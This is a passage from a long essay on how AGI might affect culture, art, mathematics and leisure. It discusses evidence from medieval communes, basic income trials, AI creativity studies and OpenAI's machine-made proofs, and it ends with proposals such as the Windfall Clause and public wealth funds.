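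They also recorded whether each city was a commune, meaning it largely governed itself. Merchants, bankers and landowners ran the communes, so these weren't democracies in the modern sense. But communes limited the power of lords and bishops, and usually protected trade and personal freedom. Some took in people fleeing persecution.

Serafinelli and Tabellini compared each city before and after it became a commune, allowing for changes that affected all of Europe in the same century. Becoming a commune was associated with about 0.7 more births per century of people who became famous, or 26 per cent of the average. Such births hadn't been rising unusually fast in these cities beforehand.

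This alone wouldn't prove that self-government helped, because a newly rich merchant class might have both won the city its freedom and paid for its paintings. But self-government spread in regional waves, for example when a war of succession weakened the local rulers, so the researchers estimated its effect using only the part of each city's change in government that followed changes in nearby cities. This roughly doubled the estimate, to 1.4 extra births per century. Communes also attracted notable people from any given city at about 1.7 times the rate that other places did.

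Wealth was a much worse predictor. Growth in a city's population generally didn't go with more births or arrivals of famous people, except that writers, composers and architects were more likely to be born in cities that had been growing, and business people were more likely to move to them. Serafinelli and Tabellini also tracked the real wages of skilled workers by decade in 18 major cities, and higher wages didn't predict births or arrivals of famous people in any field. Florence during the Renaissance and London under Elizabeth I flourished culturally in hard economic times, while Genoa was rich for centuries and produced little notable art.

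Cities with many famous artists for their size also tended to have many famous scientists and scholars. The two groups may have influenced each other, or the same conditions may have suited both, so we can't conclude from this pattern that science produced the art.

The study is the best evidence available on this question, but its measures of wealth are weak. Its figures for skilled wages come mostly from building craftsmen, such as carpenters, whose pay is a poor guide to how much a banker could spend on an altarpiece. The database also over-represents men and people well known in English, and it inevitably leaves out village choirs and anonymous weavers.

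Serafinelli and Tabellini also remove whatever changed across all of Europe in a given century, so they can't detect any benefit from the whole continent getting richer. Their data include 27 notable births in the eleventh century and 15,027 in the nineteenth. Better records and a larger population account for much of that increase, but general prosperity may have helped too.

### Cowen's defence of commerce

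In his 1998 book *In Praise of Commercial Culture*, the American economist Tyler Cowen credits markets and wealth with much of the best art of the past few centuries. A rich society has many buyers with different tastes, so a painter rejected by one can try another. Trade makes paper, pigments and instruments cheaper. Wealth can also free artists from having to sell their work. Manet and Cézanne lived largely on family money, which let them keep painting pictures that few people wanted to buy.

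Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, nevertheless recommended an early version of Serafinelli and Tabellini's paper in *What explains the formation and decay of clusters of creativity?* (2018). The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Communes protected merchants, and Serafinelli and Tabellini themselves suggest that the trading networks of Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam later helped create a market for paintings. On that reading, commerce helped culture even though a 10 per cent rise in a city's wages didn't bring it more painters.

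Cowen's case depends on well-chosen examples, and rich patrons who paid for masterpieces are easier to find than rich men who commissioned nothing. Genoa's bankers, who had plenty of money and customers, are a possible counterexample. But his point about family money is strong, because it suggests that artists often need an income that doesn't depend on selling their work.

### What people do with extra time

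In the United States, men gained about six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight, according to the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst. People spent most of that time watching television, and they spent less time reading and socialising. Watching television can be part of a flourishing culture, since a great drama needs viewers, but Keynes had a more active use of leisure in mind when he wrote about singing.

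People have spent free time they didn't choose in much the same way. Aguiar, Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied how Americans used the hours of paid work they lost in the recession after 2007. About half went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about a third to housework and childcare. Education, health care and civic activities took up most of the rest.

An older case is more discouraging. Around 1930 the textile factory closed in Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone depended on it. The sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers then borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had all day to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. But they were also very poor and had little hope of work, so Marienthal doesn't show what people would do with both time and money.

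In a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison, and a lottery decided which payment each person received. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no significant increase in education overall, although younger recipients may have studied more.

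These people had little reason to change their lives completely, because they knew that the money would stop after three years and most of them couldn't live on $1,000 a month. Someone who expected a comfortable income for life might take up the cello. But an extra hour or so a week is not much time to learn an instrument, and nothing in the trial suggests that most people would make art if they had the money.

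### Ireland's basic income for artists

The Irish government has tested giving the money to people who are already artists. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from August 2022 to February 2026 and paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers, chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. A control group of about 1,000 others got a small sum for taking part in the research. Recipients of the basic income paid tax on it but didn't have to produce anything in return (Ronald, 2026, *Ireland is paying artists a basic income in a pioneering scheme*).

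After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their art than the control group, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). About five of those hours went on making work and three on research and experiment. Recipients finished an average of 3.9 more works in six months. They also reported much less anxiety and depression, although more than half had still felt depressed or downhearted.

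Part of the gap arose because some people in the control group stopped doing arts work. The proportion of that group who had done none in the previous six months rose from 6 to 13.5 per cent over two years, while among recipients it stayed around 5 per cent. So the payment kept some people in the arts as well as giving recipients more time.

Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, report that recipients earned €500 a month more from art than the control group and about €280 less from other work. People therefore seem to have paid for at least some of the additional art. But the payment did not affect the price of commissions, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*.

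These figures may be inflated, because they come from surveys of the artists, and recipients who hoped the scheme would continue had a reason to report productive weeks. Counting finished works also doesn't measure their quality, so a novelist who spent three years on one excellent book would look less productive than a songwriter who wrote a dozen forgettable songs.

The benefit has also been unreliable. When the pilot ended, some artists said they could no longer afford their rent because they had built their lives around the payment, according to The Irish Times' *‘Enormous distress’ among current arts income recipients after new scheme announcement* (2026). The government has since made the scheme permanent, but each artist can receive the money for only three years in every six. Over 10,000 people applied for the 2,000 places, according to The Journal's *Four of five applicants for Basic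 Income for the Arts scheme*. At €325 a week, 2,000 places cost about €34 million a year, so paying 10,000 artists would cost about €170 million, more than Ireland gives its Arts Council. A richer country could easily afford that, but the minister responsible for the scheme blames its size on Ireland's budget limits.

### Artists and everyone else

Irish artists gained 11 hours a week for their art, while Americans in the cash trial gained little more than one hour a week to use for any purpose. Much of this difference probably comes from who received the money. The economist David Throsby has suggested that artists treat other jobs mainly as a way to pay for their art. If so, a graphic designer who would rather be painting will use a regular income to drop clients and paint, while someone who has never wanted to paint will use it differently. *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference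 labor supply model* (2025) examines this idea using a guaranteed income for artists in New York State, where the payments also led artists to spend significantly more time on creative work.

The Irish recipients already had skills, equipment and colleagues before the payments began. There were also few of them, and millions of people in Ireland with ordinary jobs could buy their books and tickets. If everyone received such an income, far more people might make art, but the time people have to look at it wouldn't grow as fast. Sanders and Piggott add that a larger scheme might lead more people to become artists, who might respond differently from those in the pilot.

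This evidence doesn't show that other people would waste their freedom. Few people take up an instrument in middle age if nobody taught them music as children, and three years is a short time to discover a vocation. People who grew up expecting decades of free time might prepare for it, as aristocrats once taught their children to draw, ride and speak French. Keynes's complaint about the idle rich suggests that such preparation wouldn't always work.

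### What jobs give besides money

Culture also includes everyday life, which many adults organize around a job. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, argues that governments could replace wages lost to AI more easily than the happiness and meaning people get from work. She cites evidence that losing a job substantially raises the risk of death. She also draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who fears that if machines took over people's work, people would achieve less and have fewer chances to do something valuable for others.

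The evidence on deaths may be a poor guide to a society in which hardly anyone needs a job, because people who lose their jobs today usually lose income too, often without warning, while most of their friends keep working. Marinescu also cites research on the American cash trial as a sign that extra income doesn't necessarily improve people's lives in the long run. Recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement didn't last. However, most of them still had jobs, so the trial can't show whether money would make up for losing one.

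Marinescu's own example suggests that paid work isn't essential to a meaningful life. In Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, Hirayama cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care, photographs trees and listens to old cassettes. Marinescu thinks his life has meaning because of how he approaches what he does and serves others, and that the particular job matters little. He could presumably bring the same attitude to unpaid activities such as gardening or a drama group.

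Wages reward people for turning up to work, but nothing comparable would reward them for turning up to the drama group. Marinescu worries about what would happen if social expectations didn't adapt to a world without jobs. Keynes saw a similar problem in the rich people he thought had failed at leisure, who had incomes but "no associations or duties or ties".

Money can buy only part of what a choir needs. A richer society can give more people a warm hall, a trained conductor and a free evening. But a choir also needs singers who trust one another to turn up each week, some of whom learned to read music at school. That trust comes from habit and friendship, which grow slowly and can disappear even as incomes rise.

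Culture needs some productivity, because a society in which everyone has to grow food can support few professional musicians. But productivity isn't enough to make culture flourish, as Genoa and much of the last century's free time show. Once people have enough to live on, skills, company and freedom probably matter more than further wealth. Freedom has the best evidence of the three, although most of it concerns cities gaining self-government. Serafinelli and Tabellini's estimates also suggest that cities produced fewer famous people after losing self-government, but that result is based on few cases and is much less certain. If people grew rich from AGI but lost influence over the governments that protect their freedom, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, Europe's history gives little reason to expect culture to flourish.

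## What happens to art and research when machines do the work?

If AGI were better than people at composing music and proving theorems, everyone might have more songs and theorems, while fewer people did either kind of work. Whether that would be a loss depends on what people value in an activity. They may value its *product*, such as a song, a proof or a cure, or its *practice*, which is people learning, judging and making. Marinescu draws much the same distinction in Aristotle's terms: *poiesis* aims to produce something beyond the act, while *praxis* is done for its own sake.

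Most creative work is valuable both for what it produces and for what people gain by doing it. A patient with malaria wants the drug, whether a chemist or a machine discovered it, but someone who joins a choir wants to sing, so a perfect recording would be no substitute. A proof may help an engineer, and the mathematician who found it has learned something she can teach. Employers and customers have mostly paid for the product, but this also supported people learning and doing the work, because nobody could get a proof or a film score unless a person had learned how to make one.

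### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known experiment on AI and creative variety used very short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and the third could get up to five. Six hundred evaluators rated the 293 finished stories, producing 3,519 evaluations.

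Evaluators rated stories by writers with access to one AI idea about 5 per cent more novel than stories by writers working alone, and about 8 per cent more novel when the writers had access to five. Weaker writers gained most. But the stories that drew on AI were more similar to one another. An anthology of fifty might repeat the same twist several times, even though each story would be slightly better on its own. Writers have little reason to prevent this, because each is judged on her own story. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* adds that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have an incentive to use it more, which could reduce variety further.

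Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Ideas from people who worked with AI were more creative than ideas from people who worked without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 61 per cent of those without. However, the diversity of ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations.

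*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 with ideas from people. The AI ideas were more alike in all five datasets, but the difference ranged from 0.38 standard deviations to more than 5. One comparison set 1,781 human responses against 1,710 from GPT-4, so it compared many people with one model answering the same question repeatedly. Both models are old, and these results don't show how newer ones would do.

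The loss of variety may depend on how people use AI. In a 2024 experiment with more than 800 participants from over 40 countries, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues mixed AI suggestions with ideas from earlier participants. Large numbers of AI suggestions made the group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. Culture will probably become more uniform if everyone asks the same chatbot for a plot, but it might not if people encounter AI ideas among many others.

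### Music, books and creators' incomes

AI has already greatly increased the supply of music. In January 2026 the streaming service Deezer reported receiving about 60,000 wholly AI-made tracks a day, 39 per cent of all new uploads, up from about 10,000 a day a year earlier. Few people listened to them. Deezer estimated that such tracks made up about half a per cent of streams in 2025 and judged most of those streams fraudulent, meaning that someone had used software to play the tracks and collect royalties.

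When Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 per cent failed to tell which were AI-made, so sound quality probably isn't what puts listeners off AI music. People may find music through artists they follow, friends and playlists, none of which lead them to a new track with no known artist. That protects well-known musicians better than those who write music for advertisements and waiting rooms, where few listeners care who the composer was.

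The data on books is much poorer. In 2023, after chatbots arrived, Amazon limited authors to three new self-published titles a day. It also asks authors to declare AI-generated text, but it hasn't shared those declarations with readers, so nobody outside the company can reliably count such books.

In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, 39 per cent said AI had already reduced their income. Novelists who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. The median income of full-time British authors had also fallen from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. AI is therefore likely to make an existing problem worse, though these figures can't show by how much. Much of the work most at risk, such as jingles and copywriting, also supports many artists while they learn.

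### Go and chess after the machines won

When machines became better than every human at the board game Go, people responded by playing better. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, in March 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice.

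The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it clearly rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had never been recorded in the same position, and these new moves were more likely than before to be good. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

The Go result seems to contrast with the story experiment because the two activities differ. A Go player can test a strange idea against the program and learn at once whether it works, but a writer has no such test for a plot. The Go players also had to use what they had learned in later games without help, whereas the story writers could put the machine's idea straight into their work. AI seems to improve human skill more when people practise with it and then perform alone.

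Players can improve without enjoying the game more. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity he couldn't defeat. He had learned Go as an art, and later said he could no longer enjoy it.

Go has also been losing players in Japan and South Korea, but this began well before AlphaGo. Chess has grown enormously even though a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The pandemic, a popular television series and live streaming helped Chess.com, the largest chess website, reach more than 200 million registered accounts by 2025. The number of accounts overstates the number of active players, but a game can clearly stay popular after machines surpass people at it, because spectators want to see people compete and amateurs want to play.

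### More papers on fewer topics

Science is different because most of its funders want results. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

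Across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent fall in the range of topics that researchers studied. Scientists also engaged with one another 22 per cent less, as measured by how often papers that built on the same earlier work cited each other. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict protein shapes from a database that biologists had been building for about fifty years. A field with few records, such as the study of a little-studied soil fungus, gives an AI system much less to learn from.

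The individual gains may partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably do so first. The papers also go back to 1980, so much of the AI in them was nothing like a modern chatbot. A fall of 4.6 per cent is small beside a threefold rise in output, and patients might accept it if the popular topics were the ones most likely to produce cures. But important discoveries sometimes start in fields that looked unpromising, and a scientist who moves to a data-rich topic to advance her career doesn't bear the loss if those discoveries are missed.

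### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics offers the clearest recent example of machines producing results without people doing the work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

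On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 further problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI therefore published manuscripts on roughly one problem in eleven. It didn't publish the failures, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks it should, because open science includes them.

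OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The rest need human readers. A specialist who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 30 years to read the 719 that remain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

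Even after a computer check succeeds, people must confirm that the code proves what they think it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes result didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

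A similar difficulty arose in late October, when OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Millennium problem on Yang-Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of "existence" that the official statement of the problem excludes. If he is right, the proof could be correct without solving that part of the problem.

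Mathematicians disagree sharply about the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had produced the result on the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, would instantly deserve a Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work rather better. Another mathematician told a colleague that one paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it out (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026).

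These reactions are compatible, because a result can be both magnificent and almost unreadable. When it is both, mathematicians have gained a true statement that nobody yet understands.

### Thurston on human understanding

The American mathematician William Thurston would probably have called such a gain incomplete. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, instead of assuming progress consists of proving theorems. In 1976, two mathematicians had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many of their colleagues were dissatisfied. Thurston thought people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that their dissatisfaction had little to do with doubting it. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding."

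Thurston had seen what happens when results arrive faster than understanding. In the 1970s, he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject and advised students to avoid it. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought this happened partly because his papers relied on ideas he hadn't taught anyone else. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking, and a community of researchers grew up around it.

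Something similar may be happening now on a larger scale. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says the October release wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians and made others afraid to discuss their work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Buckmaster isn't neutral, since he has accused OpenAI of copying his approach to Navier-Stokes, which the company denies. But a student who has spent three years on a problem loses something if a machine solves it first, even if the answer is correct and free to read.

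Twenty-five Fields medallists have turned Thurston's point into a public complaint. In a declaration published on Tao's blog, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because a person could hardly solve one without it. Mathematicians then simplified the solution until students could learn it. The medallists fear that if companies treat problems as a benchmark, they will collect the answers without seeking the insight or making the solutions easier to learn.

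In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no one person has completely absorbed. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for doing well on a measure the profession chose.

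Thurston's essay is also more partisan than people who quote it usually acknowledge. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised mathematicians for announcing results without full proofs and had used Thurston's work as an example (*Mathematical Illustration* (2026)). In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his exceptional power shouldn't assume informal understanding would be enough for everyone else.

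Nguyen and Doğan are right that the profession never lived up to Thurston's ideal. But in Nguyen's example, people use results that somebody understood, at least in part. A theorem that no person understands can still help an engineer design a safer aircraft, so Thurston's being right or wrong affects only its value to mathematics as a practice, not its value as a product. AI could also help people understand results. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang-Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it, though someone still has to read and work through them.

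OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on major AI-made results. The independent group of mathematicians that advises the company says people need time after publication to understand the work (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)). The funding is intended to benefit research practice, but the benefit lasts only as long as OpenAI chooses to pay.

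### Danaher's games and Bostrom's utopia

John Danaher's worry about lost achievement, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), applies well beyond mathematics. Achieving something means bringing about a worthwhile result through one's own effort and skill. Someone who asks an AGI for a cancer drug and receives one has helped produce a wonderful result but has achieved very little. Danaher calls this break between what people do and what happens in the world *severance*.

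As a remedy, Danaher suggests games of many kinds, including elaborate virtual worlds, where he thinks people freed from work could find skill, friendship and achievement. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. So a machine that puts balls into holes more efficiently wouldn't make her round pointless.

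Chess supports his view, but Lee's retirement suggests that games won't satisfy everyone. Games also can't replace every achievement. A doctor who cures a child has helped someone else, and she wouldn't get that from winning a tournament. If machines cured all the children, the world would be much better, but she would still have lost that way of helping others.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Work would be unnecessary, and so would much of what people now do with their leisure. People would have no practical need to exercise if a pill could keep them fit, and they would have less reason to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might look after a baby better than its parents could.

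He thinks life could still be very good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences, such as a deeper appreciation of music. They could take up activities for their own sake or adopt goals they had invented. Their ties to other people and to traditions would also give them things to do that no machine could do for them, such as attending a friend's wedding.

Danaher and Bostrom both accept that much of human effort could become unnecessary. Pietinalho, Luoma and Statler resist this idea in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They draw on the economist Edmund Phelps, who argued that an innovative economy is valuable partly for the experience of creating. Workers try new methods, investors back hunches and customers take a chance on products that may prove useless. Pietinalho and colleagues fear that if AI directed all this, entrepreneurs would become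 like today's delivery drivers, who follow an algorithm's instructions.

They also claim that AI can't produce anything truly new because it learns from past data. That claim looks much weaker after the events of 2026, and their examples include a 2023 chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar. They might answer that people still decide which problems are worth solving. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own questions, because the questions were too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI hasn't said whether the model did.

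Their point about experience still holds. The experience Phelps describes is hard to reproduce in a game, because an inventor doesn't know whether her idea will work and other people may depend on the answer. AGI could leave people free to invent things, but they would know that a machine could have done it sooner. Some would mind this no more than an amateur cook minds the existence of restaurants. For others, perhaps including many of the most ambitious, it would spoil inventing altogether.

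### Which goods need people

People could get cures, true theorems, background music and cheap tuition as by-products. A company might develop a drug for profit, or an AGI might develop it for reasons of its own, and it would work just as well. But people can't gain understanding this way, at least without the brain editing that Bostrom imagines, because even with a free and excellent textbook, the reader still has to understand it. Likewise, only people who have taken part can have skill, achievement, friendship in a choir and the ability to tell a good proof from a bad one.

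Machines could supply plenty of variety if people asked for it, but people who judge works one at a time won't notice when it is missing. If AI systems made most of what people read and heard, as in the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people would need enough practice making their own work to notice the sameness and want something else.

Art and research have also depended on money from what they produce. Universities employ mathematicians partly because other people need mathematics, and advertising agencies have paid many young composers while they learned. In that sense the practice was a by-product of meeting demand, and AGI could end it by meeting the same demand more cheaply. Chess survived the arrival of stronger computers because amateurs play for pleasure and spectators pay to watch people. A young mathematician has no such audience, and if her employer wants only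 theorems, it will have less and less reason to pay for the years she needs to understand one.

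## What could turn incidental gains into secured ones?

An income that nobody could take away would let a young mathematician spend years on hard problems even if her university no longer paid for her training, or let an accountant spend years learning the cello. Companies, politicians and researchers have proposed several ways to provide such an income from the wealth AGI might create. The proposals differ in who pays, who can object if the money stops, and whether they would still work once employers no longer needed people.

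### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The promise would work like an income tax, with bands that depend on the size of the world economy.

| Company's profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit within this band that it gives away |
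|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2,412 billion it owes 1 per cent, or $24 billion, and on the remaining $2,320 billion it owes 20 per cent, or $464 billion. It gives away $488 billion in all, a little under a tenth of its profit.

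World output is about $120 trillion, so the obligation would start at a profit of $120 billion a year. If NVIDIA matched its latest quarterly profit for a whole year, it would earn about $261 billion and owe only $1.4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make operating losses, would owe nothing.

Shareholders would bear the cost, so it matters when a company signs. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1 per cent chance of such a windfall would have given up about $650 million in expected value by signing in 2019, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They think American courts would accept the promise, because courts judge directors by what they could reasonably expect at the time. For example, when Facebook's board approved share options for Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the company was worth about $100 million, and nobody could have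 known that he would later make more than $5 billion from them.

Signing the Clause would cost more now that investors expect enormous profits, but perhaps not much more. If Anthropic earned the $160 billion a year that would justify its $2 trillion valuation, it would owe $400 million. The Clause is meant for companies that earn more than 1 per cent of world output, and it becomes expensive only for them.

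A signed contract is stronger than a mission statement if somebody outside the company can sue to enforce it. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns lasted only until the company wanted more capital. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes and creative accounting. For example, a company could keep its profits low for years by spending everything it earned on research. They admit that good drafting can't stop a company that is determined to break its word. People wouldn't need jobs to benefit from the Clause, but courts would have to be able to collect from a company with perhaps a tenth of the world's income.

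An alternative is to tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better, and would excuse a company from part of its promise if its taxes were high enough. But persuading a few companies is quicker than winning a majority for tax reform, and a company can send money abroad more easily than a government can. *Democratising AI* (2023) also presents the Clause as a middle way, because taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories made monopoly profits.

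### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of a population, as Norway's oil fund does. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed one for the United States. Every year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would get an equal portion. Altman estimated that this could pay each of them about $13,500 a year within a decade. Existing shareholders would pay for much of it, because their stakes would shrink. A sole owner who bought no new shares would own about 78 per cent of the company after ten years.

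According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes a fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Altman had specified in 2021 where the money for such a fund would come from, but the paper leaves that decision to policymakers and AI companies.

OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which accompanies the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". That seems too harsh, since the paper asks for higher taxes on companies like OpenAI. But in its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026)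 backed state AI safety laws by name and mentioned public wealth funds only briefly, among the ideas it was willing to help develop.

OpenAI soon went further in private, proposing to give the American government 5 per cent of its shares, then worth about $42.6 billion, the Financial Times reported on 2 July. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) explains that Altman wanted Washington to hold equal stakes in the other leading American developers too. It wasn't clear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* adds that the plan would probably need Congress's approval. No agreement appears to have followed.

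Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a much larger version in June. His bill would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts issue enough new shares to give the public half of each company. He argues that the public has a claim because AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) puts the resulting fund at nearly $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give every American just over $1,000 annually.

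Sanders told AP that the public wouldn't lose money if AI shares crashed. The fund would have paid nothing for its shares, but its payments would shrink if their value fell. Ordinary savers would also bear some of the cost, because pension funds own shares in many of the companies.

### What a 5 per cent stake would pay

If the American public owned 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $50 billion. A fund that could pay out 4 per cent of that each year would have $2 billion to share among about 340 million residents, or roughly $6 each.

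A basic income of $12,000 a year for every resident would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. At the same 4 per cent, the fund would need assets of about $102 trillion, nearly the world's annual output.

| Public stake | Combined value of the companies | Payment per resident each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 trillion | $6 |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $59 |
| 5% | $100 trillion | $588 |
| 50% | $100 trillion | $5,882 |
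| 50% | $204 trillion | $12,000 |

If the stake were only 5 per cent, the companies would have to be worth about $2,040 trillion. So a stake that small cannot replace wages unless AGI makes the economy many times larger.

The fund also needs cash to pay people, and a company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends. The fund could sell 4 per cent of its shares each year, but its stake in the company would fall from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent after 20 years. If the share price rose quickly enough, people would still get larger payments, though their representatives would have fewer votes.

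Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes another worry, that the government would own part of the companies it regulates. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The conflict is probably mild with a 5 per cent stake. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would reduce each person's yearly payment by about 60 cents. The conflict would become serious if the fund paid people enough to live on. If it paid everyone $12,000 a year, the same fall in value would cost a family of four $4,800 a year, and few politicians would vote for the rule.

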